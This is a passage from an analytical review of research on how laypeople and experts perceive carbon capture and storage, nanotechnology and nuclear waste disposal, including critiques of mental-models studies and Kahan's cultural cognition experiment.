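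These groups learned something about other energy sources, but the film was about CCS, and they did not review ten technologies in a common format. One group per country is too few to compare countries, although the concerns were similar in all six. Upham and colleagues also describe a French survey in which 59% of people approved of CCS after a basic introduction and 38% after learning about the risks. They suspect that studies disagree partly because the source, content and amount of information differ, but they could not identify which matters most.

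### Where opinion stands now

In the official survey figures that ClimateXChange cites in its review, 24% of Scots said they knew at least a fair amount about CCS, compared with 20% across the United Kingdom. Opposition in Scotland rose from 8% in 2023 to 13% in 2025, mostly because more people were strongly opposed. Support stood at 41% in 2025, slightly below Wales and Northern Ireland. However, the 2023 survey included only 363 Scots, and with samples of that size, a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

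The review's conclusion matches the Pittsburgh team's: people are more cautious about CCS as an isolated technical fix than as part of a wider move away from fossil fuels. Support is often conditional. In one British poll, 45% said the country should use CCS only if it was the cheapest way to cut emissions, and 28% said only if there was no other way.

Acceptance can also depend on what happens after a project opens. The developers of a storage project at Decatur, Illinois, consulted the public early and intensively. The stored carbon dioxide later moved from its original position underground. Although this did not affect the local groundwater, the public was outraged, and the state banned carbon dioxide storage in 14 counties.

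## What stood in for expert knowledge before the hazards of nanotechnology were known?

Engineers could tell the Pittsburgh participants roughly what a coal plant with CCS would cost and how much carbon dioxide it would release. In the mid-2000s nobody could have given similar estimates for nanotechnology. Toxicologists did not know which of the new materials would harm people or at what dose, and they had not agreed on how to measure a dose. Researchers who wanted to compare lay beliefs with expert knowledge had to find a substitute for the expert account or drop the comparison.

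### Why there was no expert account to draw

Below about 100 nanometres, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, the chemical and electrical behaviour of a material can change radically. Industry wanted nanoscale materials for this reason, but the same change meant that a substance with a good safety record in bulk might do harm as a nanoparticle. *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011) recalls that in 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that regulators should treat the nanoscale form of a material as a new chemical. The academies also preferred the plural "nanotechnologies", because the materials, processes and products were so varied that a single category would mislead.

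Toxicologists had studied other fine particles, including those in the air and debris from medical devices. Kara Morgan (2005), in *Development of a Preliminary Framework for Informing the Risk Analysis*, warned that extrapolating from that research might add uncertainty instead of resolving it, since engineered particles could have properties of their own. A few screening studies of health effects had appeared and many more had begun, but she thought a full understanding could take years or even decades.

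Scientists lacked some of the data they needed. They also had competing ideas about which property made a particle toxic, how it moved through the body and what damage it did there, so they could not be sure which factors belonged in a diagram.

### A framework to be filled in later

Kara Morgan interviewed nanotechnology researchers about what they already knew or suspected. She arranged their answers into a set of influence diagrams that followed the steps of a risk assessment, from the properties of a substance to people's exposure, the dose they receive and the harm that follows. An arrow in such a diagram might run from the size of a particle to how deep it travels into the lungs.

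The arrows recorded what researchers thought might matter and had no data behind them, so nobody could use the diagrams to calculate how dangerous a given particle was. She thought the framework could still help sort particles by how likely they were to pose a risk, so that laboratories would study the most worrying ones first, and that scientists could add their results to it as they came in.

That seems a sensible way to plan research, but it would make an awkward baseline for scoring laypeople. An interviewee would get credit for matching an expert's conjecture that small particles travel further into the lungs, but none for saying that nobody knew yet, though in 2005 that was often the better answer. Because the framework served a decision about safety, it also left out what the products were for and who would profit from them. And it depended on which researchers she asked, a serious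 limitation given how much specialists turned out to differ.

### Software as the expert diagram

In a European project, Malsch, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) used the design of a computer program, SUNDS, as their expert diagram in *Comparing mental models of prospective users*. SUNDS helps companies and regulators weigh up products that contain nanomaterials. Its simpler level has six parts, three for benefits (to the environment, the economy and society) and three for risks (to workers, to consumers, and to public health and the environment). A more demanding level requires detailed data on similar topics.

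The lines in this diagram divide a subject into headings rather than showing what causes what, so none of them is equivalent to the arrow from radon to lung cancer. The diagram's main attraction is that experts could accept it without agreeing on whether any nanomaterial was dangerous.

The team consulted prospective users in four rounds. Thirteen people filled in a survey at the project's opening meeting in 2013, 27 gave telephone interviews, and 24 attended a workshop. In the final survey, from June 2016 to March 2017, 36 people rated how important each part of the program was to their work. Of these, 19 came from industry, ten were regulators, and the rest were researchers, consultants and insurance experts.

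Of the ten regulators, at least nine rated each of the three risk parts in the simpler level as highly important, while half gave economic benefits a low rating. Among the 18 industry respondents who answered, 72% considered economic benefits important and 77% considered risks to workers important, so concern about safety was common in both groups.

The samples are small enough for one person's scores to change the averages noticeably. In the earlier interviews, 13 people from industry scored possible features from 1 to 10. One of them thought some features deserved either a 10, because the information would be so useful, or a 1, because a program probably couldn't supply it. Industry's average for data on toxic effects was 8.0 or 7.3, depending on which of that person's scores the researchers counted.

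A bigger weakness is that the diagram was not independent of the people compared with it. The designers had shaped SUNDS partly around what users asked for in the earlier rounds, as Malsch and colleagues acknowledge, and most respondents to the final survey had already taken part in an interview or workshop. A close match between the users' priorities and the program would therefore prove little. A low rating doesn't reveal a gap in knowledge either, since a regulator who ignores economic benefits may understand them well but have no authority to consider them. The study could show software designers what their customers wanted, but it could not identify mistaken beliefs about nanomaterials, and it did not include the general public.

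### How the experts differed

Both substitutes relied on specialists, so it matters how far specialists agreed. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, surveyed 404 of them in the United States and Canada in 2010. The sample had 180 scientists and engineers who worked on the materials themselves, 121 who studied effects on health and the environment, and 103 from government agencies. One question asked whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks:

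| Group | Benefits outweigh risks | Benefits *greatly* outweigh risks | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers | 81% | 61% | 11% |
| Health and environment researchers | 66% | 44% | 16% |
| Government specialists | 58% | 28% | 23% |

Some of this gap exists because the government specialists were more reluctant to judge. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 91% of the scientists and engineers and 75% of the government specialists thought the benefits were greater, which narrows the gap from 23 percentage points to 16.

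The three groups agreed much more on how to rank the uses by risk. When they rated 14 applications and situations, government specialists saw the most risk and scientists and engineers the least, but their ratings followed a similar pattern. All three groups rated computer chips the least risky, and they differed most over workers' exposure. An expert baseline that only ranked applications by risk might have been feasible in 2010, although one that stated how dangerous they were was not.

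Beaudrie and colleagues also asked the specialists to rate ten other hazards and technologies, including pesticides, vaccines and nuclear power. Specialists who saw more risk in these also saw more in nanotechnology, and these ratings were the best predictor of how they rated nanotechnology. Group membership alone explained about 4% of the variation in nanotechnology risk ratings. Adding the specialists' backgrounds, attitudes to regulation, views on how new the risks were and ratings of other technologies raised this to 39%.

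Experts who lacked data seem to have relied instead on their general view of technology. The survey can't quite establish this, because some people rate everything high on a four-point scale, and believing that the risks are new and uncertain is already close to believing that they are high.

In *Great deeds or great risks*, Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues (2016) found that specialists of all kinds saw nanotechnology as an opportunity, but those from physics and chemistry tended to leave out risk. Toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists included both, and environmental scientists were divided. A framework built from interviews with chemists could therefore have lacked whole branches that toxicologists would have included.

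Comparisons between experts and laypeople gave contradictory results. Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts about 20 nanotechnology applications and three other hazards. Both groups rated asbestos as far riskier than nanotechnology, and laypeople saw more risk in nanotechnology than experts did. But *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* cites an early study in which experts were more worried than laypeople.

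The 2007 survey's wording may explain part of this. Its descriptions warned people that nanoparticles might spread through the environment and enter the body, with largely unknown effects. A German team, discussed below, argued that this warning triggered fears people would not otherwise have had. If so, the laypeople were reacting to the warning, and their answers are poor evidence of how worried the public was. Either way, there was too little toxicity data to tell which group was closer to the truth.

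### What laypeople had instead of a mental model

Priest, Lane and colleagues (2011) had planned to use the mental-models method in *Envisioning Emerging Nanotechnologies*. They began with 33 students at the University of South Carolina, hardly any of whom had a clear idea of what nanotechnology might be or how it might work. Some mentioned smallness or the iPod nano. The students did have expectations about technology in general, such as that it brings progress and always carries some risk. The researchers call these expectations a "template", a set of blanks that a person fills in with the details of whatever is new.

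The researchers then recruited 76 South Carolina residents, including business leaders, members of the environmental group Sierra Club, churchgoers and daycare workers. In 2007 interviewers asked each of them open questions, read out a short definition, gave them a questionnaire about specific uses and risks, and finished with more open questions. This order let the researchers record first impressions before giving any information, which the early CCS interviews had not done.

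Before hearing the definition, 51 of the 76 participants had a positive impression of nanotechnology. After hearing it, 62 expected more benefits than risks. Half named medicine as the main benefit. The risk mentioned most often, by 28 people, was unexpected consequences. One participant, aged 59, had seen many things that seemed beneficial at first but later proved to have side effects. This concern is reasonable for a technology with few safety data, but it contains no beliefs about nanoparticles that a researcher could check against an expert diagram.

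Vague beliefs were also hard to code. When two people independently coded the answers, they agreed well on simple questions but poorly on several that asked for reasons. Scores for those questions ran from 0.22 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Priest and colleagues therefore report no percentages for them. People's reasons are the most important data in a mental-models study, so the poor agreement may be a better argument against using the method here than the lack of an expert baseline.

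The questions probably influenced the answers too. Fifty-three of the 76 interviewees expressed ethical concerns, whereas people in earlier focus groups had raised none, and one had said that "materials don't have ethics". The team doubts that attitudes had changed. The new interviews included questions about who would gain and who would bear the risks, which probably led people to think about ethics.

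The panel answered three more surveys, the last in late 2009 or shortly after, and their views barely changed. Among the 34 people who completed all four, the average rating of benefits rose from 3.85 to 3.98 on a five-point scale, and that of risks from 2.98 to 3.13. Neither change was statistically significant. Of 22 questions about benefits, risks and regulation, only one showed a significant change, which is about what chance alone would produce.

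This is weak evidence about South Carolina as a whole. The people who stayed were twice as likely to have a graduate degree as those who dropped out, and about a third as likely to be African American. A modest shift could also go undetected in a group of 34. Still, growing alarm would probably have left some trace, and there was none, even though the number who had heard of nanotechnology in food packaging rose from 7 to 20.

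*The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) reports on a German project that looked more closely at why people were so favourable. Researchers interviewed 30 people individually and 20 in two groups, then surveyed 1,000 by telephone in 2007. Even when pressed, almost no one could give any explanation, right or wrong, of how nanotechnology worked. They had noticed phones getting smaller and knew of self-cleaning surfaces, which Germans associate with the lotus leaf and so with nature. Many hoped for new medical treatments and a cleaner environment. Simons and colleagues conclude that the goodwill came from hope and fascination rather than knowledge.

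In the German survey, which offered no neutral answer, 77% said they felt good or very good about nanotechnology. A survey of Americans the year before had asked the same question with a neutral answer, which 78% chose, and only 11% felt good or very good. The countries differ, but the lack of a neutral answer probably explains most of the gap. Many of the Germans' favorable answers seem to have been pseudo-opinions, like the grades Dutch respondents gave CCS.

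Simons and colleagues note from other surveys that people who knew more about nanotechnology were far more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. This complicates the argument that support came from hope rather than knowledge. Knowledge may have made these people favourable, or people who like technology may read more about it. The American survey was part of a project that tested this by giving some people balanced information.

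When interviewees thought about loose particles, some recalled asbestos or fine dust, and their vague unease became a definite fear. Most people already rejected nanotechnology in food, and they liked a product less the closer it came to the body, except in medicine. Simons and colleagues warned that opinion could suddenly turn against nanotechnology if the news linked it with actual harm.

### Asking about purposes and control

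Some researchers concluded that the lack of an expert baseline mattered less than it seemed, because the public's most important questions were not about toxicology. Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden (2007), in *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics*, describe nanotechnology as a test case for "upstream engagement", which means involving the public before much of the research and development has happened and people have firm attitudes.

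Organisers of such a project ask people whether society needs the technology, who will own it, whether anyone can foresee and regulate its dangers, and who will be responsible if something goes wrong. More toxicity data would help answer the question about dangers, but could not settle who should own the technology. In their 2011 review, Pidgeon and colleagues cite standards for doing this well. Organisers should avoid casting scientists as "experts" and everyone else as "nonexperts", let both sides talk, and have a measurable effect on policy.

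*Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues, 2009) reports on four half-day workshops in the United States and Britain. In both countries, participants talked more about benefits than risks, and they viewed energy uses much more favourably than uses in health and human enhancement. Their views differed more by application than by country, although the researchers had expected larger national differences because the two countries had regulated risks so differently. The national differences were subtler, and included how far participants trusted companies and governments and how fairly they thought the benefits would be shared.

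Barbara Harthorn, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in Scientist Live. She said that people who felt an urgent need for new energy technologies saw high benefits and less risk, whatever the materials or environmental risks involved. British opinion of CCS had similarly improved once people learned what it was for. Harthorn's explanation also implies that a single question about "nanotechnology" averages opinions of uses that people judge quite differently.

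Four workshops are too few to say much about two nations, and the organisers chose which applications people discussed. Upstream engagement still has the problem of the briefing, since someone must describe a technology that participants have barely heard of. It is also badly suited to finding errors, because a worker who wrongly believed that a paper mask would stop nanoparticles could spend an afternoon discussing ownership without the mistake coming up.

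It also assumes that people want to be involved. In the South Carolina panel, 31 people thought the public should have more say over technology, but 32 thought it had enough already. The researchers had recruited most of the panel through community organisations, so its members were probably more politically active than their neighbours.

Pidgeon and colleagues also worry in their review that a workshop or even a survey might create fears that would not otherwise exist. One study they describe found that labelling products as containing nanotechnology made people see more risk and less benefit. The extra caution may be justified, so labels and workshops aren't necessarily a mistake. But researchers who invite people to think about possible harms should not report the answers as what the public already thought.

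### How far did the feared backlash occur?

Scientists and companies had feared a repeat of the fight over genetically modified food, and environmental and consumer groups had called for strong rules before large-scale use, but the 2011 review describes a much quieter decade. In 11 surveys that asked about familiarity, just over half of respondents said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. In seven of the nine surveys that asked people to weigh benefits against risks, the benefits came out ahead, though on average 44% of respondents were unsure.

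Between 2000 and 2009, newspapers in the United States and Britain published little about the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology, and usually did so when scientists had raised a concern. No major accident occurred. Campaign groups such as Greenpeace stayed in the discussion, in sharp contrast to their role in the debate over biotechnology. The public generally viewed nanotechnology favourably, with food the main exception. In a 2007 American survey, 7% said they would buy food enhanced with nanotechnology, 29% said they would not, and most of the rest wanted to know more first.

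The timing and number of upstream engagement projects make it unlikely that they explain the calm. Pidgeon and colleagues cite a review of 18 deliberation projects across Europe and North America, too few to have reached most of a public that had largely never heard of the subject. The lack of an accident and the thin press coverage are simpler explanations. In 2016 Bertoldo and colleagues still described nanotechnologies as relatively little known to the general public. The calm therefore does not refute the German warning that opinion could turn once people associated the word with a frightening story.

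## Does balanced information bring people's opinions closer together?

Pollsters in the mid-2000s repeatedly found that the few Americans who knew something about nanotechnology liked it better than everyone else did. Many commentators concluded that the rest of the public would like it more as they learned about it. In December 2006, a team that included Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, tested this by giving only some participants a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's benefits and risks. The average opinion was almost identical in the two groups, but people with different values were further apart in the group that had read the account.

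### Two scales for values

The team was testing cultural cognition, the thesis that people judge risks in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. The idea grew out of work by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that disputes about danger are partly disputes about how society should be run. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan describes two scales for measuring those values.

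One scale runs from hierarchy to equality and measures how far people agree with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, which here means believing that society should look after its members even if that limits their choices. A typical statement on this scale is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Dividing both scales in the middle produces four groups, of which hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians usually disagree most about environmental risks.

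Kahan's explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to believe that something their group admires does harm. Individualists value commerce, and a claim that a product is dangerous could justify restricting it. People who respect hierarchy may take the same claim as criticism of those in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians already associate industry with inequality and selfishness, so they believe the claim more readily. None of this has to be deliberate. Someone may lose standing among her friends if she disagrees with all of them about a risk, but being wrong about it usually has no consequences for her.

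Douglas herself thought the scales had an American feel, and Kahan suspects that they would perform poorly if simply translated for use in another country. Some of the statements also come close to opinions about risk policy. Someone who agrees that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money is close to saying that she opposes new rules on pollution. So it isn't very surprising that the scales predict such views in surveys, and an experiment is a better test.

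### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed about 1,850 American adults online, and published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* the following year. All the participants read two sentences explaining that nanotechnology works at the scale of atoms and molecules and can give materials unusual properties. About 1,500 people read only this. The other 350 or so, assigned at random, also read one paragraph on benefits and one on risks, in varying order.

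The benefits paragraph listed products such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and food containers that kill bacteria, and mentioned possible uses in medicine, in making energy cheaper and in cleaning up the environment. The risks paragraph said that research was inconclusive, that some materials might harm people who inhaled them, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security.

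Everyone then chose one of four answers, from "the risks will greatly outweigh the benefits" to "the benefits will greatly outweigh the risks". Scored from 1 to 4, so that a higher number is more favourable, the averages were:

| Group | No information | With information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
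| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Without the information, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists, though chance could explain the gap. With the information, hierarchical individualists were more favourable. The two communitarian groups were less favourable by the same amount, so views about the individual and the community seem to have mattered more than views about hierarchy. On its own, the hierarchy scale was statistically significant only by a lenient test.

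Kahan's chapter reports a much wider split in the same experiment. Without information, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. With information, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so.

These percentages are predictions from a statistical model, and the 23% can't be the actual share of the egalitarian communitarians in the table who gave a favourable answer. If it were, their average would be only 2.46 even if all of that 23% chose 4 and everyone else chose 2, and the reported average was 2.57. The model's figures presumably describe people with stronger values than the typical member of each group. For ordinary members, the gap was 0.24 on a scale spanning three points. Kahan (2010) overstated the result in *Fixing the Communications Failure* when he wrote that readers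 "immediately splintered into highly polarized factions".

The evidence is also weaker than the sample size suggests. If the 350 readers divided evenly, each of the four groups had fewer than 90. The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction, and they also compared people in several other ways. The widest split was by race. Black participants averaged 2.32 without the information and 2.02 with it, while white participants averaged 2.67 and 2.76. Liberals and conservatives also diverged, but Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly. Kahan and colleagues point out that race and ideology tend to correlate with the values they measured. That may be right, but other comparisons also showed the division, and race showed it more clearly than the value scales did.

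### Does knowledge persuade people, or do favourable people seek it out?

Among people who received no information, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. A survey can't show whether learning about nanotechnology made people favor it or whether people who already liked technology were more likely to learn about it, because it measures their knowledge and opinions after both have formed.

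The experiment could at least partly test whether knowledge persuades, because the researchers decided who read the information. If it does, people unfamiliar with the technology who read the two paragraphs should have been more favourable than those who did not. Both groups averaged 2.51. Some readers were more favourable and others less, and the differences cancelled out.

In the survey, people familiar with nanotechnology also saw less risk in guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power, the internet and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced their concern about these other risks. Something else probably made them both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology. They were more often male, white, educated and individualistic. In the team's model, an individualistic white man with a PhD had a 63% chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, while an African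 American who was otherwise average had a 10% chance.

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, a short summary of the research, says commentators confuse cause and effect. The experiment supports part of that criticism, because reading two paragraphs did not make people more favourable on average, and nobody should expect a leaflet to do so. But people who have followed a subject for years know far more than two paragraphs can tell them, and the experiment can't rule out that this kind of knowledge makes people more favourable. The researchers also didn't observe anyone seeking information. They inferred from a correlation that people's values led them to it, and values and personal characteristics together explained only a small part of who was familiar with nanotechnology.

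### Were the readers biased?

Kahan thinks readers gave more credit to whichever paragraph suited their values, and he describes the resulting conflict as one over facts rather than values. The answers to the outcome question don't show this, because the question was whether benefits would outweigh risks, and people who understand and believe everything in the text can still disagree about that. For example, a communitarian might care little about stain-resistant trousers and a lot about invisible monitoring devices, while an individualist who likes new products might weigh them the other way.

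The researchers would have needed to ask about the facts separately to tell bias from a difference in priorities, such as by asking how likely inhaled particles were to cause disease. If the two groups gave different answers after reading the same paragraph, bias would be a better explanation. The distinction matters when designing a communication because clearer wording might correct a misreading, but there is no reason to expect it to change what people care about.

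An experiment on the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, gives better evidence that people use their values to decide whom to believe. Kahan and his collaborators invented several male experts with different looks, such as a suit and grey hair or a denim shirt and beard, and publications that hinted at their values. Readers with traditional values opposed compulsory vaccination for schoolgirls more strongly when a traditional-looking expert attacked it, and egalitarian readers supported it more when an egalitarian-looking expert defended it. When the researchers swapped the arguments, so that the traditional expert was in favour and the egalitarian against, the division between the two groups disappeared. The arguments were the same, so the match between reader and expert must have made the difference.

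### First impressions

*Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), by James Druckman and Toby Bolsen, reports experiments on how facts compete with other influences on people's opinions of genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon. Some participants read a frame, an argument that draws attention to one aspect of the subject, such as cheaper energy or a danger to health. Adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive, and facts mattered no more than background influences such as people's values. Once people had a clear opinion, they judged new facts partly by whether the facts agreed with it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. There was a hint of something similar in the earlier Dutch surveys on carbon storage, where a few lines about the technology's purpose raised the grades people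 gave it about as much as a long briefing did.

People can form an initial opinion from very little information. In the CCS experiment described earlier, Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi found that a single sentence for or against the technology still affected people's feelings after they had all read the same balanced text. Wyoming residents had helped write the sentences, and participants chose whether theirs would be about nature, the economy or their state's independence. The sentences had almost no content. One said that CCS would not harm nature, and its opposite said that it would.

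The remaining gap of 0.36 points was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. People who had started with a favourable sentence also rated the contents of the text more favourably (4.81 compared with 4.55 on a seven-point scale). The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the text. They had also learned about equally from it, so a knowledge test would not have shown the difference between them.

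Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi conclude that people interpreted the text in the light of their first impression. The random assignment shows that the opening sentence affected both people's ratings of the contents and their final feelings about CCS, but it is harder to show that one led to the other. The two correlated at 0.78, but someone who has just come to like the technology may rate everything about it highly. People also answered in a single session, so the study doesn't show whether the difference lasted until the next day or would last until a public debate.

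### What has held up

The nanotechnology result has appeared in many places, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2007) appears to report the same survey, and a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) describes the finding again. Together with the 2008 working paper, the 2009 article and Kahan's chapter, these make at least five publications, probably all based on one experiment. No independent team seems to have directly replicated it.

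The evidence for the biased-reading explanation is mixed. Kahan based it on a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read conflicting studies and moved further apart. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for this kind of backlash in three large experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found none (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020). Their result makes it unwise to assume that evidence generally drives people apart, but it doesn't refute Kahan's nanotechnology finding, because most of his participants had no opinion to defend and read arguments on both sides.

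Nanotechnology did not become politically divisive. Kahan and colleagues had warned that it could divide the public as nuclear power had, and that opinions might split further in real life than in the experiment, because people choose news that suits them. They also said that this was not inevitable. A decade later, most people still knew little about nanotechnology, and few had taken sides. Perhaps the division never came because hardly anyone encountered the arguments, in which case the prediction has not really been tested.

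The best-supported finding is that a short balanced text does not necessarily make people more favourable towards a technology on average, even when people who already know about it are more favourable. It is plausible that readers' values push their opinions in different directions, and there is some experimental evidence for this. It is much less certain how large the effect is and whether it occurs outside the United States.

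### Reporting a briefing's effects by group

Researchers who brief people before an interview usually worry that the text will push everyone the same way. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that the text can also divide people, and that the average can hide the division. A researcher who looked only at the top row of the table would conclude that the two paragraphs had no effect.

Researchers should report the results of a briefing for groups with different values as well as overall. They need to ask about values separately from the technology, preferably before people read anything about it. Kahan describes short versions of his two scales with six statements each, so this adds only twelve questions. Outside the United States, researchers would need statements that fit local disputes. Every study also needs a comparison group that answers without a briefing, because otherwise a gap between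 groups might have existed before the briefing.

The interviews are too few to measure this division or to compare several briefings. They can reveal how different people understand the same sentence, which the nanotechnology experiment left open. The follow-up survey has to measure the division, so it must be large. The American CCS questionnaire of 2004 went to 126 people, far too few to detect differences that Kahan's team could only just detect with 350 readers and 1,500 others.

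Researchers should also choose in advance which groups to compare. If they compare people by sex, age, race, income, party and religion, they will probably find a split somewhere, even if the briefing had no effect.

Changing the text may reduce the division. One of Kahan's two suggestions is to have experts with visibly different values vouch for the information. In the vaccine experiment, division also fell when each side had advocates with a mixture of values. By that reasoning, the Dutch committee that approved the CCS briefing was a poor choice, even if the briefing was entirely accurate, because two of its members came from Shell and none came from an environmental group.

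He also suggests presenting information in a way that affirms people's values. He thinks egalitarians would be more open to evidence that nanotechnology is safe if they knew it could help protect the environment. But his own team's text already said that nanotechnology might clean up the environment, and egalitarians who read it were still slightly less favourable than those who did not. Perhaps one phrase among many other benefits was not enough. Emphasising the uses that a particular audience will like is also hard to reconcile with giving everyone a balanced account.

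### The case for informing people early

Bruine de Bruin's Carnegie Mellon team concluded from the first-impressions experiment that communicators should inform people about CCS while most of them still have an open mind. People who think they already know about a subject are less willing to take advice, and they tend to read new information as confirming what they believe. Developers have often preferred to wait, partly because people might like CCS less once they learned more about it. The team replies that silence can make people suspect that someone is hiding the facts. It expects early information to reduce disagreements and make the remaining ones less likely to rest on misunderstandings, but doesn't promise that it will win support.

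The nanotechnology experiment complicates this, since most of its participants had heard little or nothing about the subject, yet their values still seem to have affected how they responded. People with no opinion about a technology can still have leanings that bear on it. Communicators who start early can reach people before they hear a misleading slogan, but those people will already have their values.

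A careful briefing may still be able to reach people before politicians take sides. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) ran two experiments on immigration and energy policy and found that when political elites were polarised, people relied more on party endorsements and less on the substance of the arguments. If the same holds for new technologies, a briefing will do more good before the parties take opposing positions than after. That seems a stronger reason to brief people early than the small effect of one sentence about construction jobs.

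But experts also know least in the early period. A 2005 leaflet on nanotechnology could have included little about toxicity except that nobody was sure. If it had sounded more confident, toxicologists might later have had to contradict it, and the team itself argues that a wrong first impression is hard to shift. Early communications should therefore make clear what is unknown and what might change.

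How early communication needs to start depends on the technology. ClimateXChange still saw opportunities for dialogue about CCS in 2026, 25 years after the first interviews in Pittsburgh. Communicators who wait for better evidence may have more time than those who argue for urgency suggest, though a single accident or local planning dispute can quickly use up that time.

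## Who counted as an expert on nuclear waste, and what did the public want to know?

Researchers do not need to brief people before interviewing them about nuclear waste, because nearly everyone has heard of it. Few people want it nearby, and even the Americans interviewed about carbon storage brought it up as a comparison. Specialists broadly agree that the most dangerous waste should be sealed in rock hundreds of metres underground. Researchers still had to decide whose expertise to use as the baseline, even though this familiarity and agreement should make a mental-models study easier than it was for nanotechnology. Much of the public's opposition also concerned trust and fairness, which a diagram of leaks and doses leaves out.

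Support for burial extends well beyond the nuclear industry. Oeko-Institut, a German research institute that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, considers it the only option that is safe and ethical in the long term. But agreeing on burial doesn't settle whether a particular site will protect people for hundreds of thousands of years. According to UKRI's *Rethinking nuclear waste risks*, a summary of a Cambridge engineering project, the geology, environment and society around a British repository will all change in that time, which makes any analysis of its safety highly uncertain. Expert views of a site also changed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where new findings about the rock led planners to rely more on engineered barriers. An expert diagram of that site would have needed redrawing.

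### Twenty laypeople and five experts

Skarlatidou, Cheng and Haklay (2012) applied the mental-models method to nuclear waste disposal in *What Do Lay People Want to Know*, after Britain had failed to find a site for a repository. They believed they were the first to use the full procedure to write material on the subject. They interviewed 20 laypeople and five experts, built a model from each set of interviews, and compared the two to find gaps and misconceptions. They also identified what laypeople wanted to know about nuclear waste and how to make that information easy for them to understand.

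That last step matters because people's questions may not be about the things they misunderstand. For example, someone may understand how rock slows contaminated water and still want to know why her county is on the list.

The team put the results into an online tool with information about nuclear waste and an interactive map. Users could change the weight given to each criterion for choosing a site and see how different areas fared. Because of restrictions set by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that cleans up Britain's old nuclear sites, the map showed Cambridgeshire, which nobody had proposed as a location.

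In a later trial, ten people, mostly students, tried ten versions of the tool. All ten participants most trusted a version with an extra map comparing Cambridgeshire with the rest of the country. They thought it could make the choice of site more transparent. The government's procedure at the time started with communities that volunteered and did not screen the whole country, so it did not provide the comparison they wanted. Ten people are too few to represent the country, but their request had little to do with correcting beliefs about radiation.

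### What can five experts represent?

Five experts may be enough to describe how water could corrode a canister and carry radioactive material to the surface, since most specialists would probably give a similar account, but they are too few to represent disagreement among specialists. If one specialist in five opposed burial, a random sample of five would include no opponents about a third of the time. If one in ten did, this would happen 59% of the time. Researchers also seldom choose experts at random. They approach people they can find, many of whom work for the industry or the government.

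The value of the British comparison therefore depends on whether any of the five experts was a critic of burial. If a layperson doubted that anyone can predict what rock will do over 100,000 years, five supporters of a repository might well class that doubt as a misconception, but one sceptical geologist on the panel could have persuaded the others to class it as a legitimate point of dispute.

Experts' views of nuclear waste also vary by field. Judging by Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey, *Politics and scientific expertise*, a panel of life scientists would probably see more risk in it than a panel of physicists, chemists or engineers. For *Decidedly Different*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) gave people at an American Nuclear Society meeting the same questions that a national survey had asked the public. The two groups' answers differed on most subjects, including whether the waste programme's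 managers deserved trust. The people at the meeting knew far more about reactors than the public did, but this knowledge doesn't make them better judges of whether their own industry's managers are honest.

Using more experts doesn't help if they all come from one field. The European EAGLE project interviewed about 15 laypeople each in France, Romania, Slovenia and Poland and compared their beliefs with a model drawn from about 30 nuclear experts. Some of those beliefs, which the project's researchers describe in Nuclear Engineering International, were plainly wrong. Most people thought natural radiation was harmless and artificial radiation dangerous, and many thought microwave ovens and mobile phones emitted ionising radiation, the kind that comes from nuclear waste. They also confused low-, medium- and high-level waste.

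But the researchers also count it as a gap that very few people knew that most radioactive waste comes from industry and medicine, and relatively little from power stations. That claim is about volume, and spent reactor fuel takes up little space but contains most of the radioactivity. It is also the main reason for building deep repositories. Interviewees who associated nuclear waste with power stations were therefore not far wrong, and an expert from an environmental group would probably have pointed this out.

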